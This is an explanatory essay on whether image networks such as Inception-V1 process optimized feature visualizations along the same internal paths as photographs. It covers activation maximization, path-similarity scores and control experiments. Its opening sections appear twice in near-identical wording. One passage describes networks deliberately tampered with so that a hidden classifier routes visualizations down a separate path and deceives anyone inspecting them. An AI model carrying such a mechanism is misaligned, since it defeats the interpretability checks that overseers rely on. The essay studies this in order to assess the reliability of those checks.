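# Do neural networks process optimized visualizations along the same internal paths as natural images?

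## Optimized visualizations, units and internal paths

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that recognize images. A researcher picks one small part of a trained network and synthesizes a picture that makes this part respond as strongly as possible. If the picture is full of feathers, the researcher concludes that the part responds to feathers. The technique dates from 2009, and much of what people believe about the inside of image networks comes from such pictures.

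A synthesized picture can show how a network handles photographs only if the many layers before the part under study process both in much the same way. Researchers can test this assumption, but the test only makes sense with some idea of what happens between the image and the response.

### Units, layers and activations

Much of this research uses Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It has 22 layers with trainable weights. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category in a large photograph-labelling contest. Some categories are as specific as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog".

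The first layer slides 64 filters across the image. Each filter has a 7-by-7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, so at every position it multiplies 147 pixel values by 147 weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. This produces a map, called a channel, of 112 by 112 numbers that are high wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers in the same way, and the maps get smaller and more numerous. The last convolutional stage has 1,024 channels of 7 by 7 numbers each. The network then averages each of these channels to one number, and a final, fully connected layer computes the 1,000 category scores as weighted sums of the 1,024 averages.

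A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. Its activation is its response to a given image, which is a map of numbers for a channel and a single number for a neuron. The 1,000 units in the final layer are class units. Training ties each of them to a category, so we know in advance what the "cat" unit should respond to. All earlier units are hidden units, which have no assigned category, and researchers visualize them to find out what they respond to.

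After each convolution, the network applies a rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A unit at zero passes no signal to the next layer, so the set of units that carry a signal differs from one image to the next, even though the weights are fixed after training.

Inception-V1 seems to build up its responses gradually. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. On this account, a photograph of a cat activates the "cat" unit through units for fur, ears, eyes and similar features. But the account is based largely on synthesized images, so it isn't independent evidence that the network processes them as it does photographs.

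### Activation maximization

The usual way to synthesize such a picture is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x, with the network's weights held fixed. The method looks for

x* = argmax f(x),

the image x* on which f is largest. For a channel, f has to boil the map down to one number, for example its average. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the overall magnitude of the image. Without some limit of that sort the problem can have a silly answer: a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so doubling the contrast of a good image doubles the sum, without end. With the limit in place, the best image for a first-layer unit is simply a copy of its filter.

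For deeper units no formula gives the answer, and the search goes step by step:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off f(x).
3. Compute the gradient of f, meaning how much f would rise or fall if each pixel value went up slightly.
4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises f. In symbols, x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Repeat until f stops rising much, or for a set number of steps.

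This resembles training a network, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed. The search climbs from wherever it starts, so it finds a high point of f that may not be the highest.

The bare procedure works badly on modern networks. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) set out the recipe that many researchers still follow. Olah and colleagues report that the bare procedure produces images full of noise and fine repetitive patterns that still activate the unit strongly. They compare these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They don't claim to fully understand where the patterns come from, but part of the cause seems to be that layers that shrink the maps leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search then copies into the image.

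The first of the recipe's two main remedies is to transform the image randomly before each step. The program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect after these changes, while a large curve or an eye mostly keeps its effect.

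The second remedy is for the search to adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of broad and fine waves, and a Fourier transform converts its pixels into the strengths and positions of these waves. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a procedure that starts from random wave coefficients z, converts them into an image, applies a random transformation, measures the unit's activation, and then updates z. Photographs have most of their energy in the broad waves, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert scale the coefficients to allow for this, which slows the growth of fine noise. They also remove the correlation between colour channels. Their published images took 2,560 steps each.

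In principle, the Fourier parameterization changes only the direction and speed of each search step and leaves the peaks of f where they were. It may still steer the search towards different peaks, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say it is hard to tell whether it does.

For a class unit, there is also a choice between maximizing the raw score and maximizing the probability. A final function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 class scores into probabilities, and the probability of "cat" goes up if the cat score rises or if the other 999 scores fall. Because gradient ascent raises its target by whatever means raises it fastest, maximizing the probability can produce an image that mostly suppresses the alternatives. This is the standard explanation for why maximizing the raw score gives better pictures, although Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mention another, that the softmax is hard to optimize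 through.

Researchers still use the 2017 method, although newer ones exist. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use the Fourier version as the standard baseline for their own method in *VITAL*, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies gradient ascent with random transformations to visualize combinations of units.

### What the pictures were meant to show

Instead of optimizing an image, one can search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite a unit most. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. It isn't clear how many photographs to keep or how to work out what they share, and only part of each photograph may cause the response. An optimized image seemed to avoid both difficulties. They hoped that the pattern to which a unit responds most would be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

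They worked with small networks and with images of handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and patches of natural scenes (12 by 12). They started the search for each unit from nine different random images, and most of the searches for a given unit ended in roughly the same pattern. They concluded that a unit's response appeared to have one dominant peak across all possible images, and that displaying the image at that peak characterized the unit well.

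Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a stronger argument, that optimized images can show what causes a unit to respond. Suppose every photograph that excites a certain unit shows a dog on a lawn. We can't tell from the photographs alone whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. An optimized image should show which, because the search favors adding grass only if grass raises the activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) repeat the argument in *Zoom In*, a study of how units in Inception-V1 connect, saying that everything in the picture is there because it made the unit respond more.

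I think this argument is right as far as it goes, and it establishes that the content of the picture *can* drive the unit.

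## Optimized visualizations, units and internal paths

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that recognize images. A researcher picks one small part of a trained network and generates a picture that makes this part respond as strongly as possible. If the picture is full of feathers, the researcher concludes that the part responds to feathers. The technique dates from 2009, and much of what people believe about the inside of image networks is based on these pictures.

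A synthesized image and a photograph both pass through many layers of computation before they affect the part of the network under study. Using the synthesized image to explain how the network handles photographs assumes that those layers process both in much the same way. Researchers can test this assumption, but the test only makes sense with some idea of the computation between the image and the response.

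### Units, layers and activations

Much of this research uses one network, Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, processes it through 22 layers of weights learned in training, and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category in ImageNet. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, with categories as specific as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog".

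The first layer slides 64 small filters across the image. Each filter has a 7-by-7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, 147 weights in total. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the corresponding pixel value, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. This produces a 112-by-112 map of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers process the maps from earlier layers as the first layer processes pixels, and the maps get smaller and more numerous. The last convolutional stage has 1,024 channels of 7 by 7 numbers each. The network then averages each channel into a single number, and a final, fully connected layer computes the 1,000 category scores as weighted sums of these averages.

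A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer, and its activation is its response to a given image (a map of numbers for a channel, one number for a neuron). The last 1,000 units are class units. Training ties each of them to a category, so we know in advance what the "cat" unit should respond to. All earlier units are hidden units, and people want to visualize them because no one specified what they should respond to.

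After each convolution, the network applies a rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A unit at zero passes nothing on to the next layer. So although the weights are fixed after training, the set of units that pass on a signal differs from image to image.

Inception-V1 seems to build up its responses gradually. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of a longer article, describes a progression from edges to textures, patterns and then parts of objects. On this account, a photograph of a cat activates the "cat" unit through units for features such as fur, ears and eyes. But the account comes largely from synthesized pictures, so it can't establish that the network processes those pictures the way it processes photographs.

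### Activation maximization

The usual way to synthesize such a picture is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x, with fixed network weights. The method looks for

x* = argmax f(x),

the image x* on which f is largest. For a channel, f has to boil the map down to one number, for example its average. Erhan and colleagues also fixed the overall magnitude of the image. Without some limit of that sort the problem can have a silly answer: a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so doubling the contrast of a good image roughly doubles the sum, without end. With the limit in place, the best image for a first-layer unit is simply a scaled copy of its filter.

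For deeper units no such shortcut exists, and the search goes step by step:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off f(x).
3. Compute the gradient of f, meaning how much f would rise or fall if each pixel value went up slightly.
4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises f. In symbols, x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
5. Repeat until f stops rising much, or for a set number of steps.

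This resembles training a network, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed. The search climbs uphill from its starting point, so it finds a high point of f, but not necessarily the highest.

The bare procedure works badly on a modern network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), whose *Feature Visualization* set out the recipe many researchers still follow, report that the bare procedure produces images full of noise and fine repetitive patterns that nonetheless excite the unit strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. They don't claim to fully understand where the patterns come from, but part of the cause seems to be that layers which shrink the maps leave a checkerboard in the gradient, and each optimization step adds some of it to the image.

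The first of the recipe's two main remedies is to transform the image randomly before each step. The program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect after these changes, while a large curve or an eye mostly keeps it.

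The second remedy is to adjust the coefficients of an image's Fourier transform instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the transform converts pixels into the coefficients of these waves. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) start from random coefficients z, convert them into an image, apply a random transformation, measure the unit's activation, and then update z. Photographs have most of their energy in the broad waves, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert scale the coefficients accordingly, which limits fine noise. They also remove the correlation between colours. Their published images took 2,560 steps each.

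It's less clear how the Fourier version affects where the search ends. In principle, it changes only the direction and speed of each step and leaves the peaks of f where they were. In practice, it may lead the search to different peaks, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert leave this question open.

For a class unit, one can maximize either the raw score or the probability. A last function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities, and the probability of "cat" rises if the cat score rises or if the other 999 scores fall. Maximizing the probability can therefore produce an image that mostly suppresses the alternatives. This is the standard explanation for why maximizing the raw score gives better pictures, although Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mention another, that the softmax is hard to optimize through. If the standard explanation is right, this is a small example of a general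 problem with gradient ascent, which raises the target number by whatever means raises it fastest.

The 2017 method is still used alongside newer ones. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use its Fourier version as the standard baseline for their own method in *VITAL*, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies gradient ascent with random transformations to visualize combinations of units.

### What the pictures were meant to show

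The obvious alternative to optimizing an image is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite a unit most. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with that. It isn't clear how many photographs to keep or how to work out what they share, and only part of each photograph may cause the response. An optimized image seemed to avoid both problems. They hoped that the pattern to which a unit responds most would be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

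They worked with small networks on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and patches of natural scenes (12 by 12), and started the search for each unit from nine random images. Most of the starts ended in roughly the same pattern. They concluded that a unit's response appeared to have one dominant peak across all possible images, and that displaying the image at that peak characterized the unit well.

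Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also argued that optimized images can separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. If every photograph that excites a unit shows a dog on a lawn, we can't tell from the photographs alone whether the unit responds to the dog or to the grass. We should be able to tell from an optimized image, since grass will appear in it only if grass raises the activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) repeat the argument in *Zoom In*, a study of how units in Inception-V1 connect to one another.

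The argument shows that the content of the picture can drive the unit, but not that the same content drives the unit when it responds to photographs. A very small made-up example is enough to show that the first can be true without the second.

### One unit, two routes

Suppose a late unit T receives input from only two earlier units, A and B, each with weight 1, so that T = A + B. A responds to the shape of a cat's face, and B responds to a dense texture that is rare in photographs.

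| Input | A | B | T = A + B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural photograph of a cat | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Optimized image | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |

A supplies about 95 percent of T's response to the photograph, while B supplies about 95 percent of its response to the optimized image. Someone who saw only the optimized image would call T a texture unit, which would describe almost nothing T does with photographs of cats.

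The search ends up there because the objective contains only T, so an increase in B counts as much as an equal increase in A. The gradient of T with respect to the pixels is the gradient of A plus the gradient of B, so if small pixel changes raise B more steeply than A, each step mostly raises B. The starting image is noise, which gives A no initial advantage, and A can stay at 0.5 as long as B more than makes up for it.

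Random transformations and the Fourier parameterization don't fix this by themselves. They suppress image patterns that are too fine or too fragile, and B's texture may be neither. Repeating the search from new noise may not help either. If B is easier to optimize, every run can produce the same texture and seem to confirm the result.

Optimized images often excite a unit far more than photographs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that an optimized stimulus activated the face area in a model of brain activity about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that the space of possible images may contain inputs that excite internal units without resembling anything natural. But a high response can come through either route. If A were 9.5 and B were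 0, T would still be 9.5, so telling the cases apart requires looking at A and B.

Units in real networks can be reached by more than one route. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored chains of units through Inception-V1, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. The chains inhibit each other over three layers, then feed into units that respond to both. They also describe a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Photographs use all of these routes, so neither case is an instance of the toy problem. But both suggest that units that add up separate sources, the basic ingredient of that problem, are quite ordinary.

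### Paths, and the question about them

A path is the pattern of earlier units through which an input produces a target unit's response. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) treat the network as a graph whose connections run only forward, and a path as the part of the graph that starts at the input and ends at the target unit. In the simplest version, each earlier unit is either on the path (1) or off it (0). Because units participate to different degrees, they use activations as the values instead. In the toy network, the photograph's path through the layer below T is then (4, 0.2), and the optimized image's path is (0.5, 9). Activations are a convenient but imperfect measure of participation, since a unit can be highly active on an image and still contribute nothing to the target.

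Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which visualizations and natural images reach the same unit by separate paths, so that the visualization is unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. Few people would expect such a mechanism in a network that nobody has tampered with, but it led the researchers to ask whether ordinary training produces something similar.

In a trained network with fixed weights, a photograph and a unit's optimized visualization can both strongly activate that unit. The question is whether they also produce similar responses in the intermediate units, or whether the visualization activates the target unit through units that barely respond to the photograph.

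How much the answer matters depends on what the visualization is for. Someone who only wants an input that strongly activates a unit already has one, whatever path it takes. The literature has usually claimed more. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert present their pictures as a view of how GoogLeNet builds up its understanding of images over many layers, which is a claim about the intermediate steps. Geirhos and colleagues, who report largely different paths through the first two thirds of Inception-V1, argue on their conference poster that a visualization can explain the processing of natural input only if it takes a similar path. This seems right for the stronger claim, but it leaves open how similar the paths must be, because even two photographs of different cats won't produce identical activations.

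## Comparing activations layer by layer

The similarity between photographs can serve as the missing baseline. If two photographs of cats produce activations that correlate at 0.8 in some layer, then 0.8 is roughly the most to expect between a photograph of a cat and an optimized image of one. Geirhos and colleagues used this idea to build a test they call a sanity check.

The researchers ran the test on class units because ImageNet's labels identify which photographs belong in the comparison. With a hidden unit, they would first have to decide which photographs show what the unit normally responds to, which is what they hoped to learn from the visualization. Class units are also at the end of the network, so researchers can compare optimized images with photographs at every earlier layer.

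### Three comparisons and one score

For each layer, the test needs three average similarities:

- s_same, between photographs of the same class (the same-class baseline)
- s_diff, between photographs of different classes (the different-class baseline)
- s_vis, between photographs of a class and optimized visualizations of that class's unit

The different-class baseline matters because unrelated photographs don't necessarily start from zero. Some units respond to nearly everything and others to almost nothing, so a crocodile and a pizza can produce activations that correlate somewhat. A raw correlation of 0.3 between visualizations and photographs could therefore be a good result in one layer and a poor one in another. To put all layers on the same scale, Geirhos and colleagues normalize:

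normalized path similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

The score is 1 if the visualizations are as similar to photographs of their class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 if they are only as similar as photographs of other classes are. It can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it isn't a percentage of shared units. The raw correlation can be sizeable even when the score is 0.

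The similarity itself is Spearman's rank correlation. For each image, take all the activations in the layer and replace each with its rank, so that the weakest becomes 1, the next weakest 2, and so on. If there are no ties, the correlation between two images is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of activations and d is the difference between the two ranks of the same activation. Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated orderings give 0 on average. Layers after a ReLU contain many zeros, which all share one rank, and in that case one computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

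Correlation is easiest to relate to paths when each unit is either on a path or off it. Suppose a layer has 100 units and each of two paths uses 20 of them. Two paths chosen independently would share 4 units on average. The correlation between the paths is 0 if they share exactly 4 units and 1 if they share all 20. The same reasoning applies to activations.

Geirhos and colleagues chose ranks because they want to know whether the same units respond more, regardless of whether the responses grow in proportion. This seems sensible for optimized images, which often activate units far more strongly than photographs do, because ranking limits how much one very large activation can affect the comparison.

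### A worked example with five units

Take an invented layer of five units, each with a single number as its activation.

| Image | Activations | Ranks | Σd² against cat 1 | ρ against cat 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat 1 | 9, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | | |
| Cat 2 | 8, 9, 3, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Visualization of "cat" | 3, 9, 1, 8, 2 | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Airplane | 4, 3, 9, 6, 1 | 3, 2, 5, 4, 1 | 16 | 0.2 |

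With n = 5, the denominator n(n² − 1) is 120, so the correlation between the visualization and cat 1 is 1 − 6 × 14/120 = 0.3. The normalized score is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17.

Both cats activate units 1 and 2 most strongly. The visualization also activates unit 2 strongly, but it activates unit 1 fairly weakly and strongly activates unit 4, which barely responds to either cat. Because of these differences, the visualization is only slightly closer to cat 1 than the airplane is.

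Other measures of similarity give somewhat different numbers. Pearson's correlation, which uses the activations themselves and looks for a linear relationship, is 0.92 for cat 2, 0.13 for the visualization and 0.00 for the airplane, for a normalized score of 0.13. Cosine similarity, which treats each list of activations as an arrow and measures the cosine of the angle between two arrows, is 0.97 for cat 2 and 0.72 for both the visualization and the airplane, for a normalized score of about 0.01. The visualization's 0.72 would look like a decent match to the cat if the airplane did not score the same. Lists of positive numbers always have a positive cosine, and often a high one, so the raw value is hard to interpret without the baselines.

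The measures also react differently to one extreme response. If the visualization activated unit 2 at 90 instead of 9, its Pearson correlation with cat 1 would rise from 0.13 to 0.38, while its Spearman correlation would stay at 0.3.

But Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so it falls as much when two nearly inactive units swap ranks as when two very active units do. A real layer can hold hundreds of thousands of values, and if most of them are small, changes in their order could lower the score even when the visualization activates the important units normally. Pearson and cosine are less affected because large activations dominate them, so it's useful to check whether all three measures agree on a real network.

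### The experiment on Inception-V1

A complete comparison would take absurdly long. Geirhos and colleagues count 138 layers and sub-layers in Inception-V1, where a sub-layer is a step within a layer, such as the sums before a ReLU. The largest has 802,816 values (64 channels of 112 by 112), and one Spearman correlation over that many values takes about a third of a second. ImageNet's validation set, a collection of photographs kept out of training, has 50 photographs per class. Two classes therefore give 2,500 pairs of photographs, and 1,000 classes give 499,500 pairs of classes. Over 138 layers, the different-class baseline alone would require about 172 billion correlations, or roughly 1,800 years at three per second. (The formula printed in the paper has a factor of 50 where it needs 2,500, but the stated total is correct.)

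The researchers picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and generated 10 visualizations for each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified, on the grounds that these aren't examples of what the class unit selects for. Inception-V1 classifies about 69 percent of the validation photographs correctly, so this rule would remove around three in ten on average.

Even then they computed only every 10th correlation between photographs of the same class, every 100th between photographs of different classes, and every 5th between photographs and visualizations. If they began with all 50 validation photographs from each of the ten classes, that leaves at most about 3,350 correlations per layer, which would take less than two days to compute.

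They made the visualizations with Lucent, a software library that implements Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method. By default they used 512 optimization steps, a fifth of the 2,560 used for the images published in 2017.

The test compares activations position by position, because each of the 802,816 values belongs to one channel at one place in the image. If a channel responds to a cat's ear in the top left corner of one photograph and in the middle of another, the responses count as a mismatch, even though the channel detected the same thing. This limits the measured similarity between two photographs of the same class, probably most in early layers, where the maps are large. Normalization partly compensates, because these mismatches also lower the same-class baseline.

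Normalization works poorly when the two baselines are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. With baselines of 0.30 and 0.32, an increase in s_vis from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the score from 0 to 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues therefore dropped layers where the baselines were less than 0.01 apart. The layer in this example would still have counted, even though its score would have been quite sensitive to noise.

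They smoothed the curve for the visualizations by averaging over a window of 7 layers. This would make an abrupt change at one layer look gradual in the published plot, so the position of any turning point is uncertain by a few layers.

### What they found

The normalized score stays close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rises in the last third. In many early and middle layers, photographs of crocodiles are about as similar to photographs of flowers, dogs or pizza as they are to visualizations of the "crocodile" unit. Geirhos and colleagues plot the raw correlations behind these scores but give no table of values.

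Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity lead to the same results, so the low scores are unlikely to come only from disorder among weakly active units. Cosine similarity is also much faster to compute, so the cosine analysis covers every comparison in the sample of classes and images, and its result can't be an accident of which pairs were skipped.

The shaded band around the published curve extends one standard deviation above and below it, after smoothing over 5 layers. Geirhos and colleagues intend the band as a rough picture of the spread and warn that it doesn't indicate statistical significance. A standard deviation describes how much individual values vary, not how precisely their average is known. The comparisons also aren't independent, since each photograph and each visualization appears in many pairs. With only ten classes, estimating how far the curve would move with a different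 ten would take some care.

The rise towards the end of the network is expected, because the search maximized a class score and the comparison photographs all scored highly for the same class. But that shared high score can't account for much of the rise by itself. The final layer has 1,000 class units, and if two images both activate the same unit most strongly but the rankings of the other 999 are independent, the expected Spearman correlation is only about 0.003. A substantial correlation in that layer would require agreement on many other classes too. For instance, a visualization of one dog breed might also raise the scores of similar breeds, as a photograph would.

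A high similarity score in a late layer is also weak evidence that the network processed both kinds of image along the same paths. Geirhos and colleagues point out that later activations can be similar even when they came from different paths. In the toy network with T = A + B, if T is 9, later layers receive the same signal from T whether the 9 came from A or B. The higher scores in late layers therefore don't cancel the evidence of different paths from the low scores in earlier layers.

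Low scores in the early layers may not count against optimized visualizations. These layers respond to edges and simple textures, and an optimized image could show a crocodile with unusual edges and still fairly represent the features the network uses to recognize crocodiles. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but they object that the scores stay low in layers that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert associate with parts of objects and complex concepts. If the "crocodile" visualization shows the parts by which the network recognizes crocodiles, those layers should respond to it somewhat as they respond to photographs of crocodiles.

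The middle layers seem to deserve the most weight in this comparison. In early layers, photographs of two crocodiles may produce activations hardly more alike than those of a crocodile and a pizza, so the normalized score can barely distinguish good visualizations from bad ones. In the middle layers, the class of a photograph should make more difference, so a score near 0 is stronger evidence against a visualization.

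Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations fail the sanity check throughout most of the network. They write in one passage that the different paths cast doubt on whether visualizations can explain how networks process natural images, and in another, more strongly, that visualizations "do not explain" it. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploration and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. The weaker wording fits the experiment better, because a correlation near the different-class baseline shows that the overall patterns of activation differ, but not how much each differing unit affected the class score.

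They also say that passing the check would not be enough to make a visualization trustworthy. Their example is a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose one of its units responds only to the grass, but its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass. The visualization would pass, since its activations resemble those of the photographs in every layer, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

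### Other networks and other visualizations

The sample covers only one network, one visualization method and ten class units. It includes no hidden units, which are the ones people most need visualizations for. Extending the result to them is plausible but goes beyond what was tested. Geirhos and colleagues say that the results might differ for other networks.

The closest study to a replication is *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023), a short paper that appeared while the work of Geirhos and colleagues was still a preprint. *Prototype Generation* applied a version of the test to Inception-V1 and to ResNet-18, which has a different design and fewer layers. Tagade and Rumbelow, who presented the paper as a workshop poster at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, aimed to answer the criticism by producing better visualizations, which they call prototypes.

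For ResNet-18 they show three visualizations made with Lucent and three of their own, with the raw Spearman correlation averaged over all layers:

| Class unit | Lucent visualization | Prototype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mosquito net | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Flute | 0.31 | 0.54 |

In their summary over 11 randomly chosen classes, prototypes average 0.54 and photographs of the same class average 0.50. The three Lucent images fall well below both. This agrees with the result on Inception-V1, but three images are very few, and the average over all layers doesn't show whether the gap lies in the early, middle or late layers. For standard visualizations on Inception-V1, Tagade and Rumbelow reproduce the curve from Geirhos and colleagues rather than providing an independent one.

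Their numbers aren't directly comparable with the original ones either. Instead of comparing pairs of images, Tagade and Rumbelow averaged the activations from 100 photographs of each class and compared every image with that average. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each photograph, so images tend to correlate better with an average than with each other. The five-unit example shows the effect. The average of the two cats is (8.5, 8, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5), and its Spearman correlation with cat 1 is 0.97 and with cat 2 is 0.87, although the cats correlate with each other at only 0.8. (With just two photographs the effect is exaggerated, since each makes up half of the average.)

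In the early layers, the prototypes score above 1, so they are closer to the class average than real photographs typically are. Tagade and Rumbelow call this "super-normal" and treat it as a strength, since they want an image that represents the whole class. But the average activations of a class may not match those of any photograph, and an image close to that average can still lack combinations of activations that individual photographs have. So a score above 1 on this version of the test doesn't mean that the network processes a prototype more naturally than it processes a photograph.

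Tagade and Rumbelow made their prototypes by adjusting pixels directly instead of Fourier coefficients, penalizing large differences between neighbouring pixels, and tuning the random transformations for path similarity. Selecting partly for path similarity is a legitimate way to build a better visualization, but it makes the score less useful as independent confirmation that the visualization is better.

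Even with these reservations, some prototypes synthesized for class units score about as well as photographs on Tagade and Rumbelow's version of the test. Low scores therefore don't appear to be inevitable for synthesized images, and may reflect the particular method used. The result from Geirhos and colleagues is best understood as applying to the 2017 recipe, at least until someone runs other methods through the original pairwise test.

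The evidence for vision transformers is more indirect. These networks divide an image into patches and exchange information between them, whereas Inception-V1 slides filters across the image. No one seems to have published a repeat of the path-similarity test on vision transformers. Görgün and colleagues did produce visualizations for two of them and for three convolutional networks, but evaluated the visualizations in other ways, such as checking whether the network assigns a visualization to the class it is supposed to represent. With the standard Fourier method, this rate was only 25 percent for the transformer ViT-L-16, 17 percent for the transformer ViT-L-32, and 21 percent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

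They also measured the distance between visualizations and photographs with FID, which compares the features of two collections of images. Lower values mean more similar collections. With features from ViT-L-16 itself, the FID was about 991 for the Fourier method and 126 for their own method, VITAL. So standard visualizations seem to produce unusual internal responses in at least one transformer. But FID reduces two collections to a single number, so we can't tell from it which layers respond differently or whether the difference is as large as that between unrelated photographs.

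Outside criticism of the original test is also hard to find, and the paper appears to have no public peer reviews. Its appendix reports one question from an anonymous reviewer, who asked whether the visualizations fail simply because they are so unlike the network's training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues ran extra comparisons to answer this question.

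## Choosing comparison images and ruling out other causes of a low score

The reviewer asks about distribution shift. Any sufficiently strange image might scatter activations across the early layers, whether or not it was optimized.

A visualization that takes a different path because it looks strange is still a poor guide to how the network handles photographs. The remedy would be different, though, because the problem would be how the images look, not gradient ascent as such. Other explanations are more serious problems for the result, because they could produce a low score even if the network processed visualizations and photographs in much the same way. For example, the features might be in different places, or the two baselines might be too close together for the score to measure anything.

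### Unfamiliar images

To answer the reviewer, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet and differs from it only mildly, but standard models are still roughly 10 to 15 percent less accurate on it. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") shares no classes with ImageNet.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) introduced NINCO in *In or Out?* because existing collections of supposedly unfamiliar images contained many familiar objects. They checked 400 random images from each popular collection, and in Places, 59.5 percent of the clear cases showed an object from an ImageNet class. For NINCO, they inspected every image themselves and kept 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. With a contaminated collection, the control would have tested a smaller shift than intended.

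Within each collection, Geirhos and colleagues computed new same-class and different-class baselines. They kept the original s_vis, measured against ImageNet photographs, and normalized it with the new baselines. If unfamiliarity alone makes activations diverge, two NINCO photographs of donuts should produce very different activations. This should sharply lower the same-class baseline and give the visualizations a much higher normalized score.

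In both collections, photographs of the same class stayed much more similar to each other than visualizations were to photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either distribution shift plays no role in the low scores, or the visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

The second possibility remains a serious one. NINCO consists of photographs, and *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) follows a standard benchmark in treating it as a "near" collection, visually similar to ImageNet. Some of its classes closely resemble ImageNet classes. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the detector with the best average result accepted 98 percent of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals as familiar, and its underlying network often classified them as sea lions.

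The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tampered with contain a small classifier that detects visualizations and sends them down a separate path. The classifier was right about 99.5 percent of the time on images held out from its training. On NINCO, the tampered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.62 percent of the photographs, so the classifier must have treated nearly all of them as ordinary photographs. This suggests that visualizations differ from ordinary photographs in a way that NINCO's photographs don't. It doesn't measure how large the difference is, because the classifier may rely on a trivial sign such as leftover noise.

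The controls also have a weakness that a more distant collection of photographs wouldn't fix. Both images in each new baseline pair come from the same collection, while s_vis always compares a visualization with a photograph. If every picture in a collection had a strong green tint, two donuts from it could produce very similar activations even if those activations had little in common with an untinted donut's.

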